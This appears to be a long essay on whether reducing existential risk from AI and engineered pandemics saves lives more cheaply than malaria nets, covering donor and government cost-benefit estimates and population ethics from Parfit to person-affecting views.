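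A donor has good reason to apply some penalty, because the cheapest option on a list of uncertain estimates tends to be one whose cost has been underestimated. The rougher the estimates, the larger this error is likely to be. She should therefore give less weight to a price of $375 based on a few guesses than to the same price based on trials.

The $450 figure for animal welfare depends heavily on how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a human's, and several commenters thought Lifland had given chickens too little weight. One of them estimated that campaigns for chicken welfare were 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's fund, but he assumed that a chicken has twice the moral weight of a human, which he admitted most people would reject. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and a successful campaign usually changes conditions for birds raised later, so a donor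 who counts only beings alive today would give these campaigns almost no credit. Many people who care about farm animals therefore care about individuals who don't exist yet, even if they have never thought of themselves as longtermists.

Lifland considered the causes roughly equal, meaning within a factor of 10 to 100 of each other, because the estimates were too fragile to support a finer comparison. So he claimed only that putting existential risk first may require caring about future people. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, made a similar comment on Twitter. He wrote that an advantage of only 4 to 20 times if future people weren't counted didn't look like a "slam dunk".

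### How much depends on the probability of disaster

The figure of $375 per life for AI is based on a 10% chance of catastrophe. The cost per life rises to $3,750 if the chance is 1%, and to $37,500 if it is 0.1%. Nets, at $5,500 per life, are cheaper if the chance is below about 0.7%.

On Lifland's inputs, saving a life by reducing AI risk still costs slightly less than saving one with malaria nets, if the risk is at Nanda's threshold of 1%. Reducing the risk of engineered disease at his threshold of 0.1% costs much more, about $30,000 per life even after the optimistic adjustment. A donor who counts only present lives and accepts these prices would need to put the risk of engineered disease above 0.1% before choosing biosecurity over malaria nets.

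These figures use a fixed relative reduction of one hundredth, which may be unfair to someone who thinks the risk is low. If AI is unlikely to escape control because the technical problem is fairly easy, $3 billion might remove much more than a hundredth of the risk. If the risk is low because the dangerous systems will probably never exist, the money might remove less than a hundredth. A sceptic therefore can't just put her own probability into the formula and keep everyone else's estimate of how much the money would reduce the risk.

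Lifland's choice of probabilities probably understates the cost of saving a life by reducing existential risk. Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes that leave most people alive, while the formula assumes that everyone dies. If only half of AI catastrophes were that deadly and the rest killed few people, the cost per life saved would double to $750. MacAskill doubts that losing control of AI would lead to extinction, and that doubt also implies a higher cost.

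Estimates of what the money achieves are even harder to check. One commenter on Lifland's post said there was no evidence that $250 billion would cut biological risk by 1% rather than 0.1%, 10% or even 50%. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* lists nine ways a funder might set a price for this work. It calls randomized trials impossible, natural experiments unlikely, and direct estimates of the reduction in risk a "maybe". It favors estimating intermediate results, which in AI safety might include the number of trained researchers.

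Estimates made since 2022 haven't settled the question. The 2023 commenter who recalled GiveWell's 40 years also claimed that work on slowing down AI could easily cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for $1 million. If an existential catastrophe would kill everyone, that work would save lives at about $1.25 each, 1/300 of Lifland's figure. Lifland had already warned that such estimates may be too optimistic, because people who think their field achieves a great deal are more likely to enter it, and a high estimate helps them stay motivated. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought even the 80,000 Hours figure was substantially too optimistic, given the AI projects that needed money.

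The commenter who saw no evidence for the $250 billion figure suggested ranking risks by expected deaths instead. On Ord's figures, AI would cause an average of 8 million deaths a year over the century and engineered disease about 2.7 million, compared with about 60,000 from all natural disasters. These numbers are a strong reason for society to look into the problem, but a donor can't use them alone to decide where to give, because her money may have little effect on even an enormous problem.

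### Errors with percentages and years

A "1% reduction" in a 10% risk can mean a relative cut, to 9.9%, or an absolute cut, to 9%. The absolute reading makes the $3 billion spent on AI ten times as effective and lowers the cost to $37.50 per life. For a risk that starts at 0.1%, confusing the two produces a thousandfold error, and the absolute reading is impossible because the whole risk is less than one percentage point. Lifland couldn't tell which sense 80,000 Hours had intended, but assumed the relative one because it seemed more reasonable.

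Confusing time periods causes similar errors. In Lewis's model, spending $1 billion reduces a single year's risk by one-hundredth, and keeping the risk down all century costs $1 billion every year. A reader of his post assumed that a single $1 billion payment would lower the whole century's risk from 1% to 0.99%, and calculated a cost of about $40 per life-year. He had counted the cost of one year of work but the benefits of a hundred years of it, and he soon corrected the mistake.

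### People alive now grow old and die

Lewis's calculation assumes extinction happens this year. If it happens in 2080, many people alive today will already have died, and most of the others will be old. Someone who counts only present people should therefore value protection against a later disaster less. A commenter reran Lewis's model for money spent ten years later, raising the average age from 38 to 48, and the cost per life-year rose from about $9,000 to about $12,000.

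To see how large the correction can be, suppose that ages are spread evenly from 0 to 70 and that everyone dies at 70. After *t* years, the share of today's people still alive is 1 − *t*/70. If a disaster is equally likely in any of the next 100 years, on average only 35% of today's people will be alive to die in it, and Lifland's $375 becomes about $1,070. The correction is larger when measured in years of life, because the survivors also have fewer years left. The share of today's remaining life-years still at stake after *t* years is (1 − *t*/70)<sup>2</sup>, which averages 23% over the century.

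The correction is much smaller if the danger is near. For a disaster equally likely in any of the next 20 years, on average 86% of people alive today would still be alive when it happened, and the $375 would rise only to about $440. The near-term case for AI safety therefore depends on when the danger arrives as well as how likely it is. Lewis thought extinction risk was plausibly lower now than later in the century, which would weaken the case further. Someone who expects AI's most dangerous period to fall within the next decade or two can largely ignore the correction.

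People who also count their children, or everyone who will be alive when the disaster comes, will make a smaller correction or none. Lewis noted that on some person-affecting views, a bomb set to go off in 1,000 years still harms the people it kills. But a donor who counts those people cares about people who don't exist yet, even if she sees no value in creating them.

The strict view also weakens the case for some giving to global health. Donations for malaria nets usually save lives within a year or two, so most of the people they save are alive when the donor gives. But the children under five whom nets will save in 2032 haven't been born yet. A student who cares only about people alive today would therefore have less reason to spend years training for a well-paid job to donate later. The difference is probably modest, because nets also save older people and spare living parents the loss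 of a child.

If extinction is very near, other ways of saving lives are also worth less. The 2023 comment pointed out that a child saved from malaria normally gains about 40 years, but only five, an eighth as much, if the world ends in five years. The full reduction applies only if extinction is certain. With a 10% chance of extinction in five years, the expected gain falls from 40 years to 36.5, which hardly affects the comparison.

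Counting years of life also assumes that death is bad because of the years it takes away. Some philosophers discount years in a person's distant future, because the self who would live them would have little psychological connection to the person who dies. One commenter guessed that the discount might be about 2% a year. Lewis's 32.5 years would then count as about 24, and the price per year of life would rise by roughly a third. But the discount reduces the value of a small child's long future even more, so it lowers the value of malaria nets at least as much as the value of reducing existential risk.

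### The next dollar

All these prices can mislead a donor if they describe what earlier donations achieved. GiveWell (2021) illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which the Against Malaria Foundation distributes nets in Nigeria. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. Another $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the charity has raised its first $1 million pays $8,000.

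Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made this objection in a comment on Lifland's post. He guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective, but he expected funders to spend at least tens of billions, and maybe hundreds, over the next few decades. He thought that donations on top of that spending would probably have returns 10 to 100 times lower than the first billion. A person who counted only present lives could therefore easily conclude that malaria nets were more cost-effective. In his view, making existential risk the top priority probably requires valuing future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one.

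Lifland found this plausible but not obvious. He thought AI safety was such a young field that the first donors might have no easy successes to fund. Todd replied that his best guess was logarithmic returns from the start, meaning that every doubling of total spending buys the same reduction in risk. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to the amount already spent. The next dollar reduces risk a tenth as much at $10 billion as at $1 billion, and a hundredth as much at $100 billion, which is the same drop Todd had described. If $375 was the right cost per life for the first billion, the later cost would be between $3,750 and $37,500, and nets would be cheaper over most of that range.

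It is hard to say how far this has already happened. The 80,000 Hours estimate was several years old when Lifland used it in 2022, and total funding is different for a donor in 2026. AI has also changed a great deal, so she may be able to fund projects that nobody could have funded then.

Diminishing returns apply to malaria as well. GiveWell's published costs per life saved are averages over past grants, and individual grants vary a lot. In March 2020 it estimated that preventive malaria medicine saved a life for $2,000 in Burkina Faso and for $8,000 in Chad. It expects its opportunities to become less cost-effective over time, because it funds the best ones first. Its grants are also growing. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes in the year to January 2026 and anticipates that its grants may approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. But more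 than 4 million young children still die each year in low- and middle-income countries, most of them from preventable causes, so a donor who turns away from existential risk because its easiest gains are gone still has plenty to fund.

### Whether anyone chooses causes this way

Alexander answered Lifland's estimates by asking who would use them. Ordinary people don't rank causes by cost per life. Someone choosing between stopping everyone she loves from dying and giving chickens bigger cages won't be swayed by a comparison of $375 with $450. Effective altruists didn't follow such rankings strictly either, since at the time they spent more on global health than on animal welfare and AI risk combined.

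Alexander added that a perfectly consistent philosopher would face many awkward questions before reaching longtermism. For example, human extinction would end factory farming, so counting animals might make it look much less bad, or even good. He also asked how the cost estimates should guide spending. If AI work was the cheapest way to save lives, he asked, should the movement spend everything on it until the best projects ran out, and how would anyone know they hadn't run out already?

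Alexander is right about how most people choose, and this supports his case for opening with the danger when talking to them. But he had used the cost of saving a life when he argued that the two framings rarely conflict. That argument holds only if a donor who counts only people alive now would choose existential risk over the alternatives. She might, if she thinks the danger is likely and near and that good projects still lack money. If she doubts any of these, she has good reason to buy nets instead. Lifland agreed that nobody should put all their resources into AI based on such rough figures. But he thought it would be very surprising if counting future generations made no difference to how much a funder should be willing to pay.

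The comparison with malaria nets is also a hard test, because to pass it, reducing existential risk would have to be the best use of money anywhere in the world. Todd accepted that it might fail but still thought the U.S. government should spend more on it, even if the government only wanted to protect its own citizens. Governments routinely pay far more than $5,500 to prevent a death at home. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, without placing any value on future generations.

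## What governments should spend to protect their own citizens

A government deciding whether to pay for a safer road usually compares the cost with what the extra safety is worth to its own citizens, rather than comparing the road with malaria nets, as a donor might. Work on existential risk can pass the government's test much more easily than the donor's. Shulman and Thornley use the government's test to argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter at all. According to Jones, Richard Posner's 2004 book had already used the value people put on their lives to argue that they should be willing to pay a lot to avoid existential risks.

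### The value of a statistical life

Most people would give everything they own to avoid certain death, so economists look at what people pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

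American agencies mainly estimate the value of a statistical life from the extra wages employers pay for dangerous jobs. European agencies tend to ask people directly how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death. The figure in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department adjusts for prices and incomes, rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. The value of a statistical life is lower in poorer countries because it measures willingness to pay, and people there have less to spend on safety.

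To value a policy, an agency multiplies this figure by the number of deaths the policy should prevent, then discounts benefits that come later. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about half as much as one today. At 3%, a life saved in 200 years counts for less than 1/300 of a life saved now. An analyst who follows these rules will give the distant future almost no weight, whatever she thinks about population ethics.

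### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley use Ord's probabilities for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. If such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a population of up to 9 billion, they estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

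They then list things the government could do about it. Most of the money would go to biology: vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, and a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater. They allow up to $10 billion for nuclear risk and the same for AI safety and governance. The total is $319.6 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. The calculation then runs as follows:

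1. The programme cuts the risk of a global catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.
2. Each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, about 0.055 percentage points.
3. With 330 million Americans, the programme saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
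5. If the government pays all the costs at the start and gets all the benefits ten years later, discounting at 7% reduces this to $646 billion.
6. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive in 2025, and their share is worth about $517 billion.

The programme costs about $1,200 per American and provides safety worth about $1,950 to each. It is therefore worth funding even if the government counts only the benefits to Americans alive today.

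Several of these choices are deliberately cautious. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. They also leave out the programme's effect on smaller disasters. But their estimate may be too generous because, like Lifland, they treat all of Ord's 10% risk from AI as a chance of mass death.

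### How much depends on the 0.1 points

The government has good figures for what Americans will pay for safety, but nobody has measured how much this programme would reduce risk. The table shows how large the reduction must be for the programme to be worth $400 billion.

| Assumptions | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Cut needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 0.062 points |
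| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 0.077 points |
| $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate | $1.61 trillion | 0.025 points |
| $100,000 per year of healthy life, 7% discount rate | $412 billion | 0.097 points |
| $50,000 per year of healthy life, 7% discount rate | $206 billion | 0.19 points |

The last two rows use a method from healthcare that values years of healthy life instead of whole lives. American researchers often cite $50,000 as the most a treatment should cost per year of healthy life gained. Shulman and Thornley object that this figure dates from the mid-1990s and would be over $100,000 if updated for inflation and growth. The programme as a whole fails at the $50,000 threshold, though they believe many of its parts would still pass.

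They defend the 0.1-point figure by imagining a huge set of worlds that match ours in everything we know and vary in everything we are unsure about. The programme has to prevent a catastrophe this decade in one of every thousand worlds, which they call a low bar. They estimate that between 18 and 19 of every thousand worlds would otherwise suffer a catastrophe, so the programme must save about one in 19 of those.

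That may well be right, but Lewis and Lifland used estimates for donors in which money removed only one hundredth of a risk. If $400 billion removed one hundredth of the decade's 1.85%, the risk would fall by less than 0.02 percentage points and the programme would fail on every row of the table. The cut of 0.5 percentage points that Shulman and Thornley prefer would remove more than a quarter of all the risk. They say their probabilities needn't be perfectly accurate, which is true up to a point, but someone who puts the decade's risk at 0.1% would have to believe that the programme could eliminate it entirely for it to pass.

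They also have an argument for pandemic spending that doesn't depend on forecasts of an unprecedented disaster. Economists have estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which suggests a risk of about 1% a year. Cutting this to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic projects would cost. Since those projects account for over nine-tenths of the programme's budget, the record of past pandemics can justify most of the spending.

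The $10 billion for AI has no such history, but it is a small sum. On the cautious assumptions in the first row, the spending breaks even if it has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe.

Costing the parts separately also helps answer an objection from Ord, who commented on the version that Shulman and Thornley posted online in March 2023. He pointed out that a government should judge each part of the programme by what it adds. If the benefits of the whole are only 1.6 times the cost, the weaker parts probably aren't worth funding, and the government should stop well short of $400 billion. Thornley replied that on more reasonable assumptions each part would plausibly be worth funding. He wrote a new paragraph with less cautious figures for the final version, published in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

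Ord also warned that government analysts usually disapprove of basing large spending decisions on speculative estimates. Thornley answered that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But there is no record of prevented global catastrophes to check an estimate against, so a finance ministry cannot easily tell whether it is biased.

### Why a government and a charity reach different answers

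A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of 5 billion deaths saves 5 million lives in expectation. At a cost of $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, about 15 times what GiveWell's figures imply for malaria nets. The same programme can be a bargain for a government and a poor choice for a donor:

| Who pays | Whose lives count | Cost per expected life | The most it should pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
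| U.S. government | Americans | $2.2 million | $3.6 million | Pass |
| UK government | Britons | About $11 million | About £2 million | Fail |
| A donor who could buy nets | Everyone | $80,000 | $5,500 | Fail |

The American limit of $3.6 million is the $7 million value discounted at 7% a year for ten years. If the U.S. government counted foreign lives equally, the programme would cost it $80,000 per life, far below that limit. Counting them has some precedent, because the Biden administration included harm to other countries when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions.

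The government's limit is what rich people will pay from their own incomes to be a little safer, while the donor's is the price of saving a life by the best other means she knows. To save lives as cheaply as malaria nets do, the programme would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1.45 percentage points, nearly four-fifths of the total risk for the decade. A donor can therefore accept all of Shulman and Thornley's calculation and still give to malaria charities.

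She might do better by trying to change government policy. Suppose a $10 million campaign had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the whole programme adopted. It would save 5,000 lives in expectation, at $2,000 each, which is less than it costs to save a life with nets. Taxpayers would pay the other $400 billion, but if the calculation is right, the programme would be worth more than that to them. Shulman and Thornley think advocates are needed because hardly anyone has a self-interested reason to work for a safer world, even though nearly everyone would benefit from one. A campaigner bears much of the cost but gets only a small share of the benefit.

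The British row comes from Ord's comment. The UK has about a fifth as many people to protect as the US, and he thought its government valued a life at about a fifth of the American figure. Together, these make the programme's ratio of benefits to costs about 25 times lower for the UK. Since the programme's benefits to Americans are 1.6 times its cost, its benefits to Britons would be about a fifteenth of its cost.

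Thornley's answer was that countries could share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion project that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when everyone would gain. Thornley found some hope in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, because the United States had reason to act whether or not others joined. An argument from national self-interest is therefore strongest in large, rich countries, and an advocate in a small country will need either other countries to share the cost or a further reason to spend the money.

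### Jones's estimate for AI

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular programme is worth its price. The economist Charles Jones instead asks how much a country should spend on AI risk before the next dollar is better spent on something else. He starts by noting that the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP in responding to COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%, and that many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

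He then roughly estimates that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, this is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. A country should pay at most this much to remove the danger completely, and how much it should spend depends on how much of the danger the money would remove.

In Jones's model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period of about ten years, an AI catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't happen, and if she survives she enjoys the rest of her life. She should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would if she spent it on herself. At that point:

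**share spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life**

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

For his main results Jones makes effectiveness depend on how much the country has already spent. He assumes that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. The model then recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

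| Assumption | Recommended spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

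Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs. In another 33.1% it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. If the risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, recommended spending would be zero.

These percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. In the main case, spending a year's GDP removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs about $85,000. Over ten years, the recommended 15.8% a year adds up to more than a year and a half of GDP, or about $134,000 per person, for a cut in risk worth about $33,000. At least in the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones seems to have compared one year's cost with ten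 years' effect. With the full cost included, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best level of spending in the main case would be zero.

This doesn't show that 1% of GDP is too much. Spending 1% for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so at $10 million per life it breaks even if it cuts the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that $1,200 per person would cut the risk by 0.055 points. If money spent on AI were anywhere near as effective, spending 1% of GDP would be easy to justify. At the effectiveness Jones assumes in his main case, that spending would remove only about a thirtieth of the risk and wouldn't be worth it.

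The 1% comes to about $280 billion a year, seven times the annual cost of Shulman and Thornley's whole programme, which includes about $1 billion a year for AI. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly large figure. They find that a government acting for society as a whole would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk from AI, even using the low probability they attribute to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But they assume that the payments would guarantee a good outcome, so the 10% is again the most society should pay for complete safety. The payments in their model also continue forever, which makes the result less useful to someone who wants to count only people alive now.

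### The overshoot argument

Shulman and Thornley think that if near-term benefits already justify much more spending, longtermists shouldn't ask the government for more than that. They describe a "strong longtermist policy" as one that assumes it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. On that assumption, even a tiny cut in existential risk would justify enormous sacrifices by people alive today. Bostrom and Posner had both made a similar point.

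Shulman and Thornley think such a policy would be a heavy burden. A government could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from any technology that carried even a slight risk. It could build self-sustaining colonies deep underground and train the residents to restart civilization. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on things that hardly affect existential risk, such as Social Security, parks and much of medicine. They call the policy democratically unacceptable because voters would soon remove a government that tried it.

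They also warn advocates against counting trillions of future lives when working out a project's cost per life, then pointing out that the result is far below what the government normally pays. This is a less obvious way of asking for too much, because if the government accepted that reasoning every time, its spending would soon exceed what most citizens would support. An advocate who relies on the government's limit on cost per life should count benefits the way the government does.

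Shulman and Thornley think longtermists would lose little by accepting this. Many of the best projects for reducing existential risk, including AI safety research and early warning of pandemics, already pass a cost-benefit test. The projects that fail it would add less, partly because other projects would already have reduced the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research halves the first chance, which cuts the total to 0.5%. A detection network then halves the second chance, which removes only another 0.25 percentage points, half of what it would have removed on its own.

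This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't establish their claim that cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a strong longtermist policy. They illustrate the claim with a graph, but say that each project's position on it is provisional. Some projects also make others more effective. For example, an early warning is more useful to a country that has stockpiled protective equipment. And a strong longtermist would still think the last 0.25 points worth a great deal of money.

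### What citizens would pay for future generations

Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis can justify government funding even for refuges if it counts what they call altruistic willingness to pay. Citizens care about wilderness they will never visit and people they will never meet, and many would pay something to protect them. Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued in 2017 that agencies should include such sums in their calculations.

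American agencies have sometimes considered what people would pay to benefit others. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on disabled access, it noted that the benefits would justify the cost even if people who don't use wheelchairs were willing to pay only pennies each. For a rule on prisons, it estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape. In 1989 a court rejected the Interior Department's way of measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people get from knowing that a wilderness exists.

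If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of humanity's distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. Shulman and Thornley believe that would be enough for extensive refuges. The $5 is only an illustration, though they cite surveys that make them hopeful about public support. Under this plan, persuading citizens of longtermism would help by increasing the amount they are willing to pay, and so the amount the government may spend.

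One objection to counting concern for others in the analysis is that if I count your benefits because I care about you, I should also count your costs, and the two may cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for the refuges we build. People who care about the distant future can give to charity, but many citizens may be willing to pay $5 only if everyone else does too, and a tax can guarantee that everyone pays.

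### A criterion for spending

Ord accepted that advocates should sometimes open with the interests of people alive today when they talk to officials, but he doubted that they should always do so. Cost-benefit analysis has some influence with civil servants who have to apply it, but it bores many voters and repels others. He thought concern for future generations could move people whom the analysis would not.

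He also disliked the suggestion that appealing to the interests of future people is undemocratic. Citizens elect representatives partly to exercise moral judgment, and we admire leaders who persuaded the public of something it hadn't yet seen, as in the ending of slavery. Thornley agreed that such advocacy is legitimate, but he objects to a government imposing large costs far beyond what its citizens are willing to bear.

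Ord thought the overshoot argument targeted a position hardly anyone holds. A longtermist can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of the present generation. In *The Precipice* he had proposed raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, with 1% of world output as a possible long-term target. Thornley conceded that many longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but objected that an official can't use the more moderate ones to decide when to stop spending. She needs to know how much a project must reduce the risk per billion dollars spent, and cost-benefit analysis gives her a figure.

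Thornley then explained that he and Shulman were proposing a criterion for what governments should fund, not trying to restrict the reasons people may give for funding it. If talking about future generations helps get worthwhile projects approved, advocates have a case for doing so. Ord replied that his and Thornley's views were close.

They still differ over what longtermists should promise. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit, in private as well as in public, to asking governments only for spending that passes the cost-benefit test once citizens' altruistic willingness to pay is included. Otherwise the public may suspect that a modest request for pandemic funding is the first step towards something much more expensive, and may refuse both. Longtermists can still try to persuade their fellow citizens to care more about the distant future, but they have to accept the smaller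 budget if they fail.

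## Whether future generations count in their own right

Cost-benefit analysis can include what citizens are willing to pay for the distant future, but it can't tell a citizen how much she ought to care about it. She first has to decide whether the absence of later generations would be a loss at all. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, posed the problem by comparing three outcomes:

1. Peace.
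2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Derek Parfit compared three outcomes, which were peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, a guess psychologists have since tested. But he believed the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was "very much greater".

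Derek Parfit held that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. If only deaths count, this ranking is wrong. With 8 billion people alive, the first war causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the survivors adds only 80 million. The ranking therefore depends on what the survivors and their descendants would have gone on to do. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken less than a second.

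For Parfit to be right, the survivors must have a good chance of rebuilding. If they don't, the war that kills 99% has already destroyed most of the future, and killing the rest adds much less to the loss. The future they would build must also be worth having on balance, and its absence must be bad enough to outweigh some 7.8 billion deaths, even though nobody would be there to miss it. Moral philosophers argue most about this last condition.

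Parfit expected two groups to agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that later people would have had. Others think the sum of happiness matters little, but care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would regret the loss of humanity's highest achievements, which are probably still to come.

### Two claims about future people

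Longtermists often introduce their view with an example of delayed harm. Hupfer, in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, repeats MacAskill's example of a hiker who drops a shard of glass and leaves it there. The hiker harms whoever steps on it, even if that person didn't exist when he dropped it. *The Further Future* has a similar case, in which a man-trap left on someone's land maims a five-year-old ten years later.

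The date of a harm seems irrelevant in itself. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, imagines that the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. If your partner's birthday were "tomorrow", you would have just as much reason to buy a present, even though the birthday would be a thousand years away. He also shows that a small discount becomes extreme over time. If people's interests lost 0.01% of their importance each year, yours would matter over 10<sup>43</sup> times as much as those of someone living in a million years.

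These examples support the claim that people who will exist anyway matter as much as we do. But if humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to step on the glass. Counting the empty future as a further loss requires another reason, usually that it is good for more people to exist if their lives are good. A person can accept the first claim and reject this one. She will want nuclear waste to stay sealed for 10,000 years in case anyone is alive then, without minding if nobody is.

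She would still have reason to prevent some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent tyranny, which would have victims in every later century. The broken glass example gives us good reason not to leave our descendants a terrible world, but little reason to make sure that we have descendants.

### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

The simplest view on which extra lives are good is the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being. Suppose 10 billion people each have a well-being of 80, for a total of 800 billion. In another world, 10 trillion people have lives barely worth living, at 0.1 each, for a total of 1 trillion. On the total view, the second world is better. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

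It is tempting to reject the total view on these grounds and say that extra people are neither good nor bad. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, shows why that is difficult. He co-founded GiveWell, and the piece is a dialogue between a utilitarian version of himself and a non-utilitarian one. The utilitarian asks his opponent to compare three worlds:

| World | Future people | Quality of life, out of 10 |
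|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion | 8 |
| B | 5 billion, plus another 5 billion | 8.1 for the first group, 7 for the second |
| C | 10 billion | 8 |

World B seems better than A because the first 5 billion people are better off and the others have good lives. World C seems better than B because half the people lose a little and the other half gain much more. It follows that C is better than A, yet the only difference between them is that C has more people.

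With slightly different numbers, the quality of life falls each round. Suppose 10 billion people start at 8. The first change raises them to 8.1 and adds another 10 billion people at 6. The second puts all 20 billion at 7.5. Each change looks like an improvement, but enough rounds lead to a vast population with lives barely worth living. So the Repugnant Conclusion is a problem for anyone who accepts the separate steps, even if they don't hold the total view.

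Parfit hoped someone would find a "Theory X" that avoided such results, and admitted he hadn't found one. According to Karnofsky, philosophers have since proved theorems that strongly suggest no such theory exists, because the intuitions it would have to respect contradict one another. Implausible implications are therefore a weaker objection to the total view than they first appear, since every rival has them too.

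The total view favours survival only if the future contains more good than bad. This is a more practical difficulty than the choice between a small flourishing population and a huge drab one, which people working to prevent a pandemic will never face. The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks that impartial reasons for prolonging the species will probably, in time, become reasons for ending it. In his view, the main reasons to continue come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations.

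### Person-affecting views

Person-affecting views count an outcome as worse only if it is worse for someone. They avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, since adding people benefits nobody who would otherwise exist, but this requirement makes it hard to explain how we could wrong our distant descendants.

*The Further Future* describes a community choosing between two energy policies. Both are safe for at least two centuries, but the Risky Policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living over that period. The community chooses it, and two centuries later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands. The policy has also changed where people worked, whom they met and when they conceived their children. A different sperm and egg make a different child, so after two centuries none of the victims would have existed under the safe policy. If their lives were worth living until the catastrophe, the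 Risky Policy wasn't worse for them, and it was better for everyone before them, so on a strict person-affecting view nothing about the choice was bad.

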